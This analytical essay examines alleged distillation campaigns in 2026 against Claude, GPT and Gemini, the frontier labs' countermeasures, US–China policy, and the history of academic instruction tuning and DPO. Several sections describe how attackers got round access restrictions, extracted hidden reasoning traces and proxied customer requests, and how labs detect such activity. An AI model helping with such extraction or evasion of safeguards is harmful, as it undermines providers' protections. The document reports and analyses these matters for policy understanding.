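The Alpaca team bought 52,000 answers from an OpenAI model for less than $500 and published the recipe. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges (each a request and the model's response) with the company's Claude models between May and July 2026 to people affiliated with Alibaba. That is about 2,900 times the number of examples in Alpaca's dataset. The method is the same, imitation, but Alibaba is a follower company whose products compete with Anthropic's. Academics had taken up the technique because it was cheap, and by late 2026 it was a subject of talks between the American and Chinese governments.

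### What the frontier labs allege

Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI began raising the matter privately shortly after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In a February 2026 memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American labs. In passages quoted by The News, OpenAI wrote that it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees getting around its access restrictions, and that these employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation.

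On the day OpenAI sent the memo, Google published a similar complaint without naming any company. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, apparently meant to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google blamed such attempts on private companies and researchers "all over the world" and didn't present them as a specifically Chinese practice.

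Anthropic has published the most detail, starting with *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* in February 2026. The table gives Anthropic's figures, which are all minimums. The June figure comes from *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank that wants the country to keep its lead in AI.

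| Company | Disclosed in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot | February | 3.4 million | Agents, programming, computer vision |
| MiniMax | February | 13 million | Programming agents, use of tools |
| Alibaba | June | 28.8 million | Agents, software engineering |
| Alibaba | September | 151 million | Reasoning traces, software engineering |
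| Moonshot | September | 23 million | Reasoning traces |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. SCSP's total of 44.8 million stops at the June disclosure. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese labs, including Xiaomi and Zhipu (now Z.ai), since February.

Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, data attached to the requests and the infrastructure behind them, and that other firms sometimes saw the same activity on their own services. It says it traced accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says it noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and that when a new Claude model came out, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its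 traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The September report also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and collected the exchanges for training. Moonshot allegedly passed on almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period.

SCSP says all these numbers are allegations from the provider that nobody has independently verified. OpenAI has disclosed less. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September) describes an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning that began in July. OpenAI linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it gave no hard evidence for the link.

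### What the volumes could mean for training

A lab can count the requests that reach its servers much more easily than it can find out what a rival did with the answers. Those counts still allow a rough estimate of scale. If each exchange contained about 6,100 tokens, the average length of the mathematics examples that DeepSeek generated for its own distilled models, the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek would total 0.9 billion tokens. That is 0.006% of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to pretrain R1's base model. The 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba would total about 920 billion tokens, or 6% of that 14.8 trillion.

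The assumption is crude, since a reply to a programming agent may be only a few lines long. But the two campaigns differ so much in size that they probably served different purposes. Gudibande and colleagues left open the possibility that a dataset closer in size to a pretraining corpus could produce broad imitation, and Alibaba's alleged collection could be such a dataset. DeepSeek's is far too small, though s1 showed that a small dataset can still help a capable model.

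According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much this grading helps a student model.

### Replies from China

The companies have said little in public. DeepSeek didn't immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo, and Moonshot and Z.ai didn't immediately respond to questions from Reuters in November. According to SCSP, Alibaba denied a separate allegation about the supply of chips.

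Chinese officials gave a fuller answer in July, when US Commerce Department officials raised the issue at meetings in Chengdu. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). By September, China was warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

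Chinese state media have treated the dispute as a question of American motives. In July, the Global Times covered reports that the Trump administration might ban Chinese models. The article, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), quoted Chinese experts who thought the United States feared losing a technological monopoly and predicted that restrictions wouldn't halt China's progress. The experts may be right about the motives, but their comments don't address whether anyone copied Claude.

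The officials in Chengdu were correct that distillation is standard. CNAS (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, notes that frontier labs routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions and that OpenAI sells tools that let business customers do so. SCSP says the difference is authorisation. But the labs draw the line in different places. Anthropic objects to covert, industrial-scale campaigns. OpenAI's definition covers any systematic and unauthorised use of a model's outputs to help train another, which could include a university project that broke the terms of use. The Frontier Model Forum, the frontier labs' joint body, says it wants to raise awareness of the problem without discouraging legitimate uses, a balance it calls particularly challenging.

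### What Chinese documents show

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use. Its examples are fairly modest:

- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and training Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on the resulting 10,750 examples.
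- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, which they refined and scored before training smaller Qwen models.
- In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan described having GPT-4o write plans for teams of programming agents, to train a smaller model to organise such work.

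These practices would also be normal in an American laboratory. Stanford researchers trained s1 on Gemini's traces, and the Allen Institute trained Olmo 3 partly on answers from GPT-4.1. The documents show how common imitation has become in China, but they are poor evidence for the covert campaigns, which nobody would describe in a published paper. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that imitation is attractive because a team pays once for an expensive answer from an American model and can then reuse it in training as often as it likes.

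Reuters found no document in which Beijing told companies to distil American models, but the government does encourage distillation in general. In January 2026, eight agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing that includes guidance supporting it. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who used o1 warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for someone else's breakthroughs.

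### How the labs defend their models

Companies' oldest defence against copying is their terms of use. OpenAI's terms already banned the development of competing models in 2023. They still restrict it, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's and Google's terms contain similar limits. Such terms don't prevent copying, but they give a company grounds to close an account or sue. They may not bind someone who gets a model's text from a third party, as Vicuna's developers did with conversations from ShareGPT.

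Account checks are meant to keep unauthorised customers out. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people had most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Stricter checks also inconvenience honest customers. In testimony to the US Senate in April 2026, Toner (2026), a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, described this as a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use. She judged that the companies' monitoring for misuse in general had mixed success.

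Once an account is open, the lab can look for unusual patterns of use. A single request for a careful data analysis is harmless, but tens of thousands of near-identical requests from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill, look like someone producing training data. Anthropic and OpenAI use classifiers (models trained to recognise such traffic) and search for connections between accounts.

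Connections between accounts matter because distillers are rare. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to a campaign, and that a classifier catches 99% of those accounts while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. Out of a million accounts, it would flag 99 distillers and about 1,000 ordinary customers, so more than nine in ten of the flagged accounts would be innocent. A lab that closed them all would lose many customers. It is much less likely to be wrong about a group of flagged accounts that share payment methods and send synchronized requests. OpenAI closes thousands or tens of thousands of linked accounts in some weeks, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. That figure is hard to interpret because it could rise when detection improves or when copying increases.

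Anthropic also shares technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as uniting against distillation.

As a fourth defence, the labs now usually show users a summary of the reasoning trace instead of the original. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained student models from the same base model on either exact traces or summaries with final answers. According to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, the students trained on exact traces did better on tests of cybersecurity skills, even after some reinforcement learning. In the company's internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the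 time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

That is a large improvement against the attacks OpenAI tried, which came from six AI models. A determined company may try other attacks, and it can still copy the final answers. O'Shei also objects that users pay for the hidden reasoning tokens and need them, since they often give the first sign that an automated process is going wrong.

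The last approach is to make the visible output less useful for training. Google mentions real-time defences that "can degrade student model performance", and Anthropic is developing safeguards with the same aim. Neither company explains how these work. The task looks difficult because the output has to stay correct and helpful to customers while being less useful for training a student model. Adding occasional mistakes probably wouldn't be enough, since Guha and colleagues found no significant benefit from removing wrong answers from reasoning data. Leaving out reasoning steps seems more promising, but summarising the reasoning already does that.

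### US policy

Distillation isn't illegal, as Reuters notes, and the US government has mostly responded with accusations and controls on chips. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, issued a memo about foreign distillation campaigns, singling out China. According to ASIS International, his economic concern is that copied models could appear to match American ones on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. In Chengdu, US officials warned that some of the activity might amount to intellectual-property theft, and in September the government publicly accused Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale.

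The most consequential measure so far is a US licensing rule. Since 19 November 2026, data centres outside China have needed a US licence to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips.

Anthropic has argued that distillation strengthens the case for export controls on chips. It says that much of the improvement in Chinese models, which people take as evidence that the controls don't work, comes from American models. It adds that copying at this scale requires advanced chips. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic was urging tighter controls on these grounds in July. OpenAI has called on Congress to legislate and to strengthen export controls. Reuters concludes from the same facts that distillation could instead undercut the chip controls by giving Chinese developers another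 route to the same abilities.

Both companies would gain commercially if their Chinese competitors slowed down. This is a reason to want independent evidence, though it doesn't make the companies' own evidence false.

### The crackdown as a test of dependence

The defences against copying might provide evidence of how much follower companies relied on American models. Losing access should delay companies that relied on them heavily, but make little difference to those that relied mainly on their own research.

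A week after the chip rule took effect, Reuters reported delays. Two people familiar with Z.ai said in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that the company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, in November but had not done so. One of them partly attributed the delay to better safeguards against distillation. The new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

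The safeguards had also slowed work at Moonshot, according to a person familiar with the company. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that the company had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

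That last figure is a forecast about chips and shouldn't count as evidence about distillation at all. Z.ai's delay is more informative, but it could have several causes:

$$\text{delay} = d_{\text{teacher}} + d_{\text{chips}} + d_{\text{other}}$$

The three terms here are the time lost to weaker access to a teacher model, to chip restrictions, and to everything else that delays large projects. From one late model, we can see only the total delay, not how much each cause contributed. The effects also may not simply add up. Distillation saves computing power, so losing the teacher should delay a project most when chips are scarce.

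GLM-5.5 was due in the month the new rule began, so the rule had hardly had time to cause the first part of the delay. Z.ai had still hoped to finish training the model by the end of the year. The rule should also affect Z.ai less than Moonshot, because Z.ai runs some of its work on Chinese chips in its own data centre, while Moonshot rents capacity abroad. But older chip controls had been in force for years, and GLM-5.5 has four times as many parameters as the model behind Z.ai's previous release. Training a model that much larger can easily run late for technical reasons.

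Tencent has also delayed its next model, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten*. In the same article, Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, blames US chip controls for the slowdown in Chinese development. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, and lists both chip controls and the distillation crackdown as causes.

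Sources also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models' progress. The US official who described the Chengdu talks said Washington considers distillation the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was one factor among several, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

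SCSP's report gives their view some support, although SCSP favours strong action against distillation. The report uses an Epoch AI index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. By SCSP's approximate readings, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 and 9 points in November 2025. Most of the narrowing therefore came more than a year before the campaigns that Anthropic described in September 2026. Earlier copying may have gone unnoticed, but the largest campaign on record can't explain that narrowing. SCSP says that the convergence doesn't establish causation and acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains.

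Moonshot's change of teacher seems to be better evidence of dependence on distillation than any of the delays. A company that got little from distillation would have less reason to look for new models to copy when the old ones became harder to use. But the change also makes the crackdown a weaker test of that dependence, because Moonshot lost only its preferred teachers. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November and says a new design lets the 750-billion-parameter model match others three or four times as large. If that is accurate, the company was still making progress of its own.

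By itself, a delay caused entirely by lost access would show only that copying had saved time. It would show that a company couldn't develop an ability without a teacher model only if it lasted and was concentrated in the skills the company had been copying, such as programming with agents. The first Z.ai and Moonshot models trained mostly under the tighter safeguards will probably not appear until 2027, and by then the chip rule will have affected them as well.

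## Where the ideas came from and what each project relied on

It is too early to say how much Chinese companies depended on American models, but the earlier projects are easier to check because most of their developers published what they built, when they built it and whose models they used. For each project we can ask whether the idea was new, whether the project could have existed without a frontier lab's product, whether frontier labs adopted the idea, and whether someone else would soon have had it anyway.

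### The order of events

In *The Turking Test*, Efrat and Levy (2020) tested whether a language model could follow written instructions without extra training. When they told GPT-2 to write a particular word from a sentence, such as the fourth, it succeeded 2% of the time, even with the wording that worked best for it. They had requested access to GPT-3 in June and were still waiting when the paper came out in October.

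The next month, Weller, Lourie and colleagues added the training in *Learning from Task Descriptions* (2020). They fine-tuned T5 on tasks phrased as questions, such as "Can I hike to a waterfall at this national park?", and tested it on questions not in the training data. Each question came with about twenty passages, and T5 got credit only if it could handle the question across all of them. It scored 12%, compared with an estimated 42% for people. This was instruction tuning, though not yet called that, on a narrow range of tasks. Weller and colleagues wrote that doing well on a standard suite of language tasks from descriptions alone was "far beyond the current capabilities of today's models". By January 2021, another group was using their dataset, ZEST, to test a different approach in *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021).

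In January 2021, OpenAI put an early version of InstructGPT on its API. According to Ouyang and colleagues, the early versions learned only from human demonstrations, without rankings or reinforcement learning. Customers rarely sent GPT-3 anything phrased as an instruction, so OpenAI's contractors had to write the first prompts. They based some of these prompts on the uses people had described when applying for access.

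| Date | Project | What outsiders could get |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | ZEST | Data and baseline models |
| January 2021 | Early InstructGPT | Use through OpenAI's API |
| April 2021 | Natural Instructions | Data |
| September 2021 | FLAN | Code for loading the data, but not the model |
| October 2021 | T0 | Models, prompts and the tool for writing prompts |
| March 2022 | InstructGPT paper | A description of the method |
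| December 2022 | Self-Instruct, Unnatural Instructions | Data |
| March 2023 | Alpaca | Data and code, with weights later |
| March 2023 | Vicuna | Weights and code, but not the conversations |

Who came first depends on what we count. Weller and colleagues published the basic idea two months before OpenAI became the first of these groups to give customers an instruction-tuned model. T0 was the first large, general instruction-tuned model in this group that anyone could download.

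OpenAI didn't explain its method until early 2022, a year after customers began using the models. Even then, it said the versions on its API used a "slightly different training method". OpenAI later disclosed in its model index that text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, which outside researchers had been using as examples of InstructGPT, had been trained without the reinforcement learning described in the paper.

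In 2021, outsiders could see that OpenAI had a model that followed instructions, but they couldn't see how OpenAI had trained it. Mishra and colleagues compared their small BART model with what they called "GPT-3". That model was davinci-instruct, apparently an early InstructGPT, which OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions.

The academic projects drew on earlier academic work. Mishra and colleagues discussed the Turking Test and ZEST, and thanked two of ZEST's developers for their input. OpenAI's method came from its own earlier research on summarising text with human feedback. The two lines of work seem to have developed largely independently, although academics knew from OpenAI's product that the goal was achievable.

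### What the projects were built on

All of the outsiders' main projects started from a model that a company had pretrained.

| Project | Main institutions | New idea | Base model | Source of the answers | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZEST | Allen Institute, Brigham Young University | Training on task descriptions phrased as questions | T5 (Google) | Crowdworkers | Google TPUs |
| Natural Instructions | Allen Institute, University of Washington, Arizona State | Reusing crowdworkers' full guidelines | BART (Facebook) | Existing datasets | Allen Institute |
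| FLAN | Google | Large-scale tuning, with whole types of task held out | LaMDA-PT (Google) | Existing datasets | Google TPUs |
| T0 | BigScience | Many varied prompts from volunteers | T5 (Google) | Existing datasets | Google TPUs and a French public supercomputer |
| Self-Instruct | University of Washington and others | A base model writes its own training tasks | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | GPT-3 | OpenAI's API and fine-tuning service |
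| Unnatural Instructions | Tel Aviv University, Meta | A tuned model writes a dataset from 15 examples | T5 (Google) | text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | OpenAI's API for the data |
| Alpaca | Stanford | A simpler version of Self-Instruct | LLaMA (Meta) | text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | Eight rented chips |
| Vicuna | LMSYS | Training on shared chats, with GPT-4 as judge | LLaMA (Meta) | Mostly ChatGPT | Rented spare chips |

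T0 needed far more computing than Alpaca's low price would suggest for an outside project. Sanh and colleagues report that one training run took 27 hours on 512 cores of TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Wei and colleagues report that tuning FLAN took about 60 hours on 128 cores, so T0 used nearly twice as many core-hours for a model about a twelfth of the size. BigScience's training runs together processed 250 billion tokens, a quarter as many as Google had used to pretrain T5. Google donated the computing for training through a research programme, and the evaluations and data processing ran on the French supercomputer Jean Zay.

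T0 also shows how hard it can be to separate insiders from outsiders. Colin Raffel, who proposed the research direction and trained the models, was by then at the company Hugging Face, but he had earlier been the lead author of Google's T5 paper. BigScience had 600 researchers from more than 250 institutions, and some worked for companies such as IBM and SAP.

Some projects were more dependent than others. Natural Instructions needed only a small model that could read and write text, and several would have worked. BigScience could have used a weaker base model, and in 2022, two years after GPT-3, it pretrained its own model, BLOOM, on the Jean Zay supercomputer. In principle, it could have built a version of T0 without Google, but that version would probably have come later and been less impressive.

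Self-Instruct needed a model good enough to invent sensible tasks. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the method might work best with larger models and so could exclude groups with little computing power. They could use GPT-3 only because OpenAI sold access to the model and a service for fine-tuning it.

Alpaca and Vicuna are different because their purpose was to learn from OpenAI's answers. Stanford and LMSYS needed those answers to build these two models, though they could have built other chatbots without them, as the volunteers behind OpenAssistant did.

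### How much was new

Natural Instructions went beyond ZEST by replacing short questions with the long guidelines that people work from. Mishra and colleagues described their work as the first to show that instructions improve generalization to new tasks. That may be true of published results on varied tasks, although ZEST had already posed the problem.

T0's central idea was almost the same as FLAN's, and Sanh and colleagues described FLAN as concurrent work. Their contributions were a single model for all the held-out tasks, stricter measurement, more varied prompts and the public release. These are mostly improvements in execution, but T0 also showed that instruction tuning could benefit models much smaller than FLAN.

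Self-Instruct has a stronger claim to a new idea. Timo Schick and Hinrich Schütze had used language models to write training data in 2021, but usually for a task the researchers had already chosen. In Self-Instruct, the model also came up with the tasks. Schick later worked on Unnatural Instructions with Omer Levy, who had helped create the Turking Test. In that project, Honovich and colleagues also had a model write tasks, but their results depended partly on the human-written data OpenAI had used to tune it.

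Taori and colleagues' Alpaca added very little to Self-Instruct's method, and Vicuna's training was mostly the same approach on a larger scale with better data. LMSYS was more original in evaluation. Anthropic had already used a model to compare answers in *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022), where it trained models on an AI's preferences, but LMSYS turned the practice into a public test of chatbots and then measured how reliable the model judges were.

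### What frontier labs took up

A company may cite work that it didn't learn its methods from. OpenAI, for example, listed FLAN and T0 as related research, but its customers were already using InstructGPT when both papers appeared. When OpenAI tried the FLAN and T0 datasets on GPT-3, it found them a poor substitute for its own. Reports that describe using an outside group's data or procedure are better evidence that a company learned from that group.

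Google drew on outside work early, adding BigScience's prompts and the Super-NaturalInstructions tasks to the data for Flan-T5. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes models whose largest version competed with GPT-4, is a clear example for synthetic instructions. Meta gave its model random pieces of code and had it invent programming problems inspired by them. The report credits this technique to Magicoder, a University of Illinois project that built on the line of work Self-Instruct had started. Meta used more than 2.7 million synthetic programming examples in fine-tuning. By the time of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra in 2026, training on synthetic instructions was so common that the origin of the practice is hard to trace.

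Using models as judges spread in a similar way. *Gemma* (2024), Google's report on a family of small open-weight models, describes how a larger model compared pairs of answers to help choose the fine-tuning data. It cites LMSYS's study of model judges. For Gemma 2, Google also trained on questions from a million conversations that LMSYS had collected, but left out the chatbots' answers. DeepSeek reported R1's scores on two tests judged by GPT-4, one from Stanford and one from LMSYS. Companies also came to care about Chatbot Arena, where Meta privately tested 27 model variants before releasing Llama 4, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

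The best-documented case is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) developed at Stanford. DPO replaces InstructGPT's reward model and reinforcement learning with a single stage of training. It starts from the fact that the reinforcement learning problem has an exact solution. If *p*_ref is the model before this training and *β* sets the penalty for moving away from it, the best possible model is

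$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute *Z*(*x*) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation can be rearranged to give the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The loss for learning from rankings depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the term with *Z*(*x*) cancels. Replacing *p** with the model in training gives

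$$L(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where *y*_w is again the preferred answer and *y*_l the other one. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose *β* is 0.1 and training makes the preferred answer four times as likely and the other half as likely. The difference inside the brackets is then 0.1 × log 8, or 0.21, and the loss falls to 0.59. The model needs no separate reward model and doesn't have to generate new answers during training, so a university group can afford to do it.

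Meta used DPO for Llama 3. It had also tried PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT, and found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. In December 2024, OpenAI added DPO to the fine-tuning service it sells. That is evidence that OpenAI thought the method useful, but not that it trains its own models with DPO.

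Even DPO's developers used company products, testing the method partly on preference data that Anthropic had published and using GPT-4 to judge some of the results. But their derivation doesn't depend on any particular model, and the base models in their experiments included some from EleutherAI, a nonprofit.

The Allen Institute's Tülu recipes have had less visible influence on frontier labs. Wang, Ivison and colleagues trained the first Tülu models on their combined datasets in *How Far Can Camels Go?*. In late 2023, Tülu 2 applied DPO to a 70-billion-parameter model, which helped show that the method worked at that size. A year later, Tülu 3 started from Meta's Llama 3.1 and added a final stage of reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers. The Allen Institute called this "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards".

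The name is now standard, but more developers have probably adopted it than learned the method from Tülu 3. OpenAI had released o1, a reasoning model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, two months before Tülu 3. DeepSeek published R1 two months after Tülu 3, too soon to have learned the method from it. The clearest reuse of the recipes is by other developers of open-weight models. For instance, NVIDIA's report on Nemotron 3 Nano (2025) describes following Tülu 3's method for writing data that teaches a model to obey precise instructions.

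This evidence is incomplete because frontier labs say little about how they train their best proprietary models, though Google and Meta describe their open-weight models in some detail. The labs may use outside methods far more than we can see, or may have developed many of the same methods first without publishing them.

### Would someone else have done it?

Several groups had the main ideas at nearly the same time. In April 2021, three academic teams posted papers on training a model on many tasks so that it would handle new ones: the Natural Instructions team, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues at Berkeley, and Qinyuan Ye and colleagues, whose project was called CrossFit. FLAN and T0 appeared about six weeks apart. Self-Instruct, Unnatural Instructions and *Constitutional AI* all came out in December 2022. In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's model criticised and rewrote its own answers to produce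 training data. Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala appeared within a month of one another.

A rough calculation shows that one group's work speeds up a discovery less when more groups are pursuing it. Suppose five groups are working separately towards a method and each would take 12 months on average, with the same chance of success every month. On average, the first success would come after 12/5, or 2.4 months. Without one of the groups, it would come after 12/4, or 3 months, so that group speeds up the discovery by less than three weeks. If there were only two groups, removing one would delay the discovery from 6 months to 12.

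The groups were connected, though. Google's researchers cited Natural Instructions as promising earlier work, and several people who worked on Natural Instructions also worked on Self-Instruct. Removing one early project might therefore have slowed the others. The calculation also treats the discoveries as identical, but T0 differed from FLAN in important ways.

Sanh and colleagues thought that dozens of organisations could have repeated their work, and that money was the main barrier. This seems even more true of Alpaca. Whether others would have developed DPO is harder to judge. In the two months before it appeared, researchers at Alibaba and Google had each published a way to learn from ranked answers without reinforcement learning. A simpler alternative to InstructGPT's method was therefore coming even without DPO, but it might have needed more compute or been less well justified.

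The open release of instruction-tuned models may have been less inevitable than the discovery of the method. Google had FLAN before BigScience had T0, but didn't release the 137-billion-parameter model. OpenAI kept its demonstrations and rankings private. If academics had waited for the companies, they would probably have had instruction-following models to use in 2021 and 2022, but fewer they could inspect.

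### Innovation or copying

The table applies the four questions to each outside project, with FLAN included for comparison. The answers in the last column are necessarily guesses.

| Project | New idea? | Possible without a frontier lab's product? | Adopted by frontier labs? | Likely soon anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Instructions | Partly | Yes, with another small model | Yes, Google used its successor | Yes |
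| FLAN | Partly | Not applicable | Yes, at Google | Yes |
| T0 | Partly | Yes, but later and weaker | Yes, Google used its prompts | Yes |
| Self-Instruct | Yes | Difficult in 2022 | Yes, through later variants | Yes |
| Alpaca | No | No | No clear evidence | Yes |
| Vicuna | In evaluation | No | Its evaluation method | Yes |
| DPO | Yes | Yes | Yes, at Meta and in OpenAI's service | Something similar |
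| Tülu | Mostly a new combination | Not as built | Little direct evidence | Most parts of it |

There is a good case that the outsiders were copying. OpenAI's customers were using an instruction-following model before any of the six best-known projects appeared. The outsiders then spent two years approaching the same result, using companies' base models, chips and eventually their models' answers. Wang and colleagues said they hoped Self-Instruct would reveal what happened "behind the scenes" of models like InstructGPT and ChatGPT. By 2023, outsiders were copying OpenAI's text directly.

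The best reply is that knowing a result is possible is different from knowing how to achieve it. OpenAI hadn't published its method when Natural Instructions, FLAN and T0 appeared, and it had used contractors, whereas academics reused old datasets. Self-Instruct reached a similar goal to InstructGPT's by a method OpenAI had not described. This reply works for most projects before 2023 but not for Alpaca, whose developers took the goal and the answers from OpenAI and most of the method from Self-Instruct.

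Supporters of the innovation reading can point out that companies with far more money and staff later adopted outsiders' prompts, their methods for generating and judging data, and DPO. They would have had little reason to do so if the outsiders had only reproduced what the companies already had. Using a company's base model also doesn't make the rest of a project a copy. GPT-3 is built on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and few people would call GPT-3 a copy.

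But GPT-3's developers could build a transformer themselves, while most outsiders couldn't have replaced T5 or LLaMA. The outsiders' methods also did more to improve how models use and present what they learned in pretraining than to add to it. Someone who doubts the innovation reading can accept that DPO was a real invention and still think that outsiders had little effect on how capable the best models became. Meta chose DPO because it worked better at scale, which is some evidence against that view, but the alternative Meta compared it with already worked.

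Much of the outside work is hard to classify as either innovation or copying. Often OpenAI or Google first showed that something could be done, and outsiders then found a cheaper way to do it, which the companies sometimes adopted. DPO is the best example, because it optimizes the same mathematical objective as InstructGPT's reinforcement learning with a much simpler training procedure.

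## How each reading changes estimates of risk

An outside project can make one part of AI risk worse and leave the rest unchanged, so it helps to estimate four quantities separately. They are the speed of progress at the frontier, the capability lag, how well controls on chips and model access work, and the marginal risk of a single publication or release. The capability lag is the time between an ability's first appearance at a frontier lab and its wide availability. Marginal risk is the risk beyond what would exist without the publication or release.

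| Quantity | Outsiders invent methods | Students copy capability | Students copy only manner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier progress | Faster, if labs adopt the methods | Unclear, because it depends on investment | Little direct effect |
| Capability lag | Shorter only if followers gain more than leaders | Shorter | Unchanged, but looks shorter |
| Controls on chips | Weaker | Weaker | Unchanged |
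| Controls on model access | Less useful | More useful, if labs can enforce them | Little to protect |
| Marginal risk of one release | Small if others are close to the same idea | Depends on what is already available | Small, but not zero |

Outside inventions speed up the frontier when labs adopt them, as Meta did with DPO. Their effect on the lag is less clear, because frontier labs read published papers too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a tenfold gap in computing power stays tenfold if everyone benefits equally from a trick. Methods that save computing weaken chip controls, since a company with a restricted supply can do more with each chip. Withholding a frontier lab's model doesn't stop anyone from using a method that works without it.

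Copying a frontier model's capabilities directly shortens the lag. It also weakens chip controls, because a student model needs less computing to learn an ability than its teacher needed to develop it. But the follower depends on access to the lab's model, which the lab can withhold, so limits on model access are most useful here.

If student models copy only their teachers' style, their lag behind the frontier labs looks shorter than it is, and a government might wrongly conclude that its chip controls had failed. Copying style still adds some risk, because a base model may already contain dangerous knowledge, and training it to answer plainly makes that knowledge available to people who couldn't have got it out of the base model.

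### A toy model of the lag

All the numbers in this model are invented. A frontier lab reaches some ability in month 24. Ten months later, a company releases an open-weight base model good enough to support the same ability, and outsiders then need 6 months to tune it:

$$\text{lag} = t_{\text{base}} + t_{\text{tune}} = 10 + 6 = 16 \text{ months}$$

If outsiders can train on the lab's answers instead, tuning takes 1 month and the lag falls to 11 months. Copying removes five sixths of the tuning time but less than a third of the lag, because outsiders still have to wait for the base model.

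Copying matters more if it also makes a weaker base model sufficient. If that weaker model arrives after only 6 months, the lag is 6 + 1, or 7 months. Results with reasoning traces suggest this can happen, since distillation from R1 improved a mid-sized base model much more than reinforcement learning without a teacher did.

An outside invention can change the frontier date as well. The table shows the month in which each event happens.

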